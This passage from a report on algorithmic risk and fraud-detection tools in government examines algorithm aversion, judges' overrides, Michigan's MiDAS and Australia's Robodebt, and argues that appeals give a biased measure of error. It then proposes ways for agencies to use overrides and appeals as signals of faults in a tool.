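Officials can also reject good advice, which researchers call algorithm aversion. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), an experiment on identifying aircraft, participants from the general public rejected correct advice 45.1% of the time, and those at the US military academy at West Point did so 44.4% of the time. It's even harder for an official to know when to reject a forecast of someone's conduct, because it has no right answer to check it against, as an aircraft's identification does.

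Abrams, Collopy and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Adopting Predictive Algorithms*, gave public defenders software that predicted the sentences their clients would receive. The lawyers had been strongly interested beforehand, and in tests the software predicted sentences more accurately than they did. Yet they used it so little that the researchers couldn't measure its effect on sentencing. In interviews, lawyers described settled working habits and doubts about the benefits. Some distrusted an algorithm that lacked information they had, even where it was more accurate. The design also raised ethical questions that reduced trust.

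Their distrust had a reasonable basis, because missing information can cause glaring mistakes, but they are a poor guide to overall accuracy. Suppose software has no data on plea agreements and is wrong by 40 months in the 5 cases out of 100 where one matters, and by 6 months in the other 95. Its average error is 7.7 months. A lawyer who is wrong by 10 months every time is less accurate on average, but will probably remember the software's five absurd predictions. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) cites research showing that people quickly lose trust in algorithms after an error, however serious it is, and more readily excuse the same mistake by a person.

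A glaring mistake is more useful as a clue to its cause. If the lawyer uses the software except in cases with a plea agreement, the average error falls to 6.2 months. Small errors spread over many cases, like OxRec's, provide no such clue.

Officials may also depart from a tool's recommendations for reasons unrelated to accuracy. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that judges deviated from sentencing recommendations in systematic ways that suggested they had other objectives. For example, a judge might accept that a young defendant is likely to reoffend but still think that youth justifies a shorter sentence. Judges also can't notice that a score is wrong if they don't look at it. In Pennsylvania, judges overwhelmingly ignored a sentencing risk tool and called it "useless" and "a waste of time", according to *Ghosting the Machine* (2023),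 which draws on interviews with 23 judges and other officials.

### Forty-four thousand findings that nobody appealed

Appeals involve the people affected, who have more reason to look for mistakes. The best evidence comes from two welfare systems, Michigan's MiDAS and Australia's Robodebt. Both were used to identify past overpayments, not to predict people's future conduct, so neither was a risk tool.

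Michigan's unemployment agency launched MiDAS in October 2013. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, the software looked for discrepancies in claimants' records, sent out questionnaires, used fixed rules to decide whether there had been fraud, and collected the money, for example by taking part of people's wages. A federal appeals court opinion on FindLaw explains that claimants could be found to have committed fraud just for not returning the questionnaire. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* reports that records obtained by the Detroit Free Press pointed to another cause of errors, a fault in importing data that often led the system to accuse people without all the information it needed.

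Judges saw the problem early. The state's Auditor General found that they had upheld only 8% of the fraud findings they reviewed and had reversed, dismissed, modified or sent back the rest, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency’s computer failed* (2016). But each ruling settled only one person's case, and the software kept producing similar findings. The backlog of appeals of all kinds peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015, and the agency didn't switch off automatic decisions until that August, 22 months after the launch.

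The agency then reviewed some of the cases itself. It examined 22,427 findings and concluded that 20,965, or 93%, were not fraud, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). After a member of Congress demanded a full review, the agency also examined the cases that nobody had appealed. The results appear in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017):

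| Fraud findings that nobody appealed | Cases | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Decided by computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Started by computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| **Total** | **62,784** | **70%** |

Only 4,955 other cases, about 7% of the total, had been resolved through appeals. The agency reversed about 44,000 findings that the appeal system had never examined. Most of the people in these cases had received too much money but hadn't intended to commit fraud. Investigators had missed many of the wrong findings. The lower reversal rate in the cases they handled suggests that they may have caught some others, but those cases could also have differed from the rest from the start.

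The appeals were good evidence that the problem was serious, but they didn't reliably measure its size. If the agency had applied the judges' 92% rate to the cases nobody appealed, it would have expected about 57,800 wrong findings, roughly 13,700 more than the review found. This comparison is rough because the audit and the review covered different periods, and because a case that a judge sends back isn't necessarily wrong.

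Compensation took much longer. Some people had lost homes to foreclosure or gone bankrupt (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). A court gave final approval to a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people in January 2024, more than ten years after the system's launch.

### A ruling that changed one debt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, compared the income that benefit recipients had reported with their annual tax records. When it lacked payslips, it spread the annual income evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year and claimed benefits in the second would appear to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those without work. The government then demanded repayment.

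In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard appeals, ruled that income averaging alone couldn't prove a debt. The 2023 report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme examined what followed. The government didn't appeal the ruling, but it kept averaging. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, so other claimants were unlikely to hear of the ruling. When one claimant brought a test case in the Federal Court in 2019, the government reduced her debt to zero before a judge could rule. It conceded a second case that November, 32 months after Carney's ruling. In May 2020 it announced refunds for 470,000 debts.

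An agency that quietly corrects every case it expects to lose may help the claimants in those cases, but it also prevents a ruling that would help others.

### Why appeals are a biased sample

To appeal against a score, a person must know that an official used one. Even people accused through MiDAS often lacked basic information. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan held that the system's forms did not adequately inform claimants that the agency was accusing them of fraud.

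The person also needs grounds for a challenge. A benefit claimant can produce payslips, but a detained defendant can't prove that he would have come to court if released. Like Eric Loomis, he may be able to challenge a wrong entry on the form, but he can rarely challenge a wrong probability.

The person then needs time to appeal, and usually help. Suppose a tool gives 1,000 people scores that are too high and another 1,000 scores that are too low. If 40% of the first group know about the score, half of those can identify a mistake, and a quarter of those find a lawyer, there will be 50 appeals. The second group won't appeal, because a low score helps them. If the agency responds by lowering everyone's score, the second group's scores will become even less accurate.

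Unequal access to help also distorts comparisons between offices. If two offices each produce 100 wrong high scores, but 20% of the people affected appeal in the first and only 5% in the second, the first office appears to make four times as many mistakes.

Complaints are easier to make than appeals because they don't require legal grounds, and advocates who help many people can recognise a pattern. Deb Fragel, a Michigan advocate, told FOX 17 that the audit confirmed what advocates had been trying to tell the agency all along. But complaints also come mainly from people who lost something, so, like appeals, they tend to miss errors in low scores.

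### Using overrides and appeals as signals

An override is an official's decision to depart from the tool's recommendation. To make overrides informative, an agency should ask officials to record their own view before they see the score, as the teams in Douglas County formed theirs. Otherwise agreement may only mean that they copied it. Officials should also choose a reason for each override, because different reasons call for different checks:

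| Reason for the override | What the agency should check |
|---|---|
| A fact on the form is wrong | The original record, then other forms that use the same source |
| The tool doesn't use an important fact | Whether outcomes differ between people with and without that fact |
| The risk is right, but another aim matters more | Nothing in the tool, though perhaps the recommendation attached to the score |
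| The score seems wrong, but the official can't say why | A sample of these cases, compared with their later outcomes |

The overall override rate is a weak signal of a fault in the tool. Suppose a tool issues 3,000 high-risk warnings a year and a fault causes 300 of them. Staff override 33% of the correct warnings and 43% of the false ones, the rate at which Allegheny's workers rejected wrong mandatory labels. The overall rate is then 34% instead of 33%, a difference that chance could easily produce. If the agency can separate the 300 affected cases, for instance because they all use one county's database, it can see the full 10-point gap, which chance would produce only about one time in a thousand.

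Agencies should compare how often staff override the tool's scores by office, group of people and source of data, and count overrides that raise the risk score separately from those that lower it. A high rate in one office could come from a faulty database, unusual clients or a manager who dislikes the tool, and the reasons staff record can help distinguish these. A low rate doesn't prove that the tool is accurate, since staff may have stopped checking its scores. A training exercise using old files with deliberately wrong scores could test whether staff still notice errors, without putting anyone at risk.

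Staff who disagree with a tool do not always override it. UConn Today's *Too Hot or Too Cold?* reports that some child welfare workers in one state manipulated the risk assessment. If a worker changes an answer until the tool produces the desired score, the records show that the worker and the tool agreed. The software should save every version of the form so that the agency can look for answers that staff changed after seeing a score.

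Appeals need a similar breakdown. Judges reversed or modified 41% of the Michigan agency's decisions in the year to September 2016. The agency points out that people often present new facts at a hearing, so a reversal doesn't always mean that the original decision was wrong on the information available. A reversal rate is more informative when an agency compares it with the rate for similar decisions made without the tool, and records whether each reversal rested on new facts or on a mistake in the original decision.

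When a decision is reversed because of a mistake, the agency should search for every case with the same feature, including those nobody appealed. For MiDAS, one such feature was a fraud finding based on an unreturned questionnaire. If staff re-examine a random 50 of those cases and find 20 wrong, the error rate is probably between 26% and 54%, enough to justify suspending the rule and reviewing the rest. For a risk tool, the search should also cover cases where the same mistake would have lowered the score, because people whose scores are too low have no reason to complain. For example, if a clerk's software attaches one man's conviction to another man's file, the first man's score may be too low.
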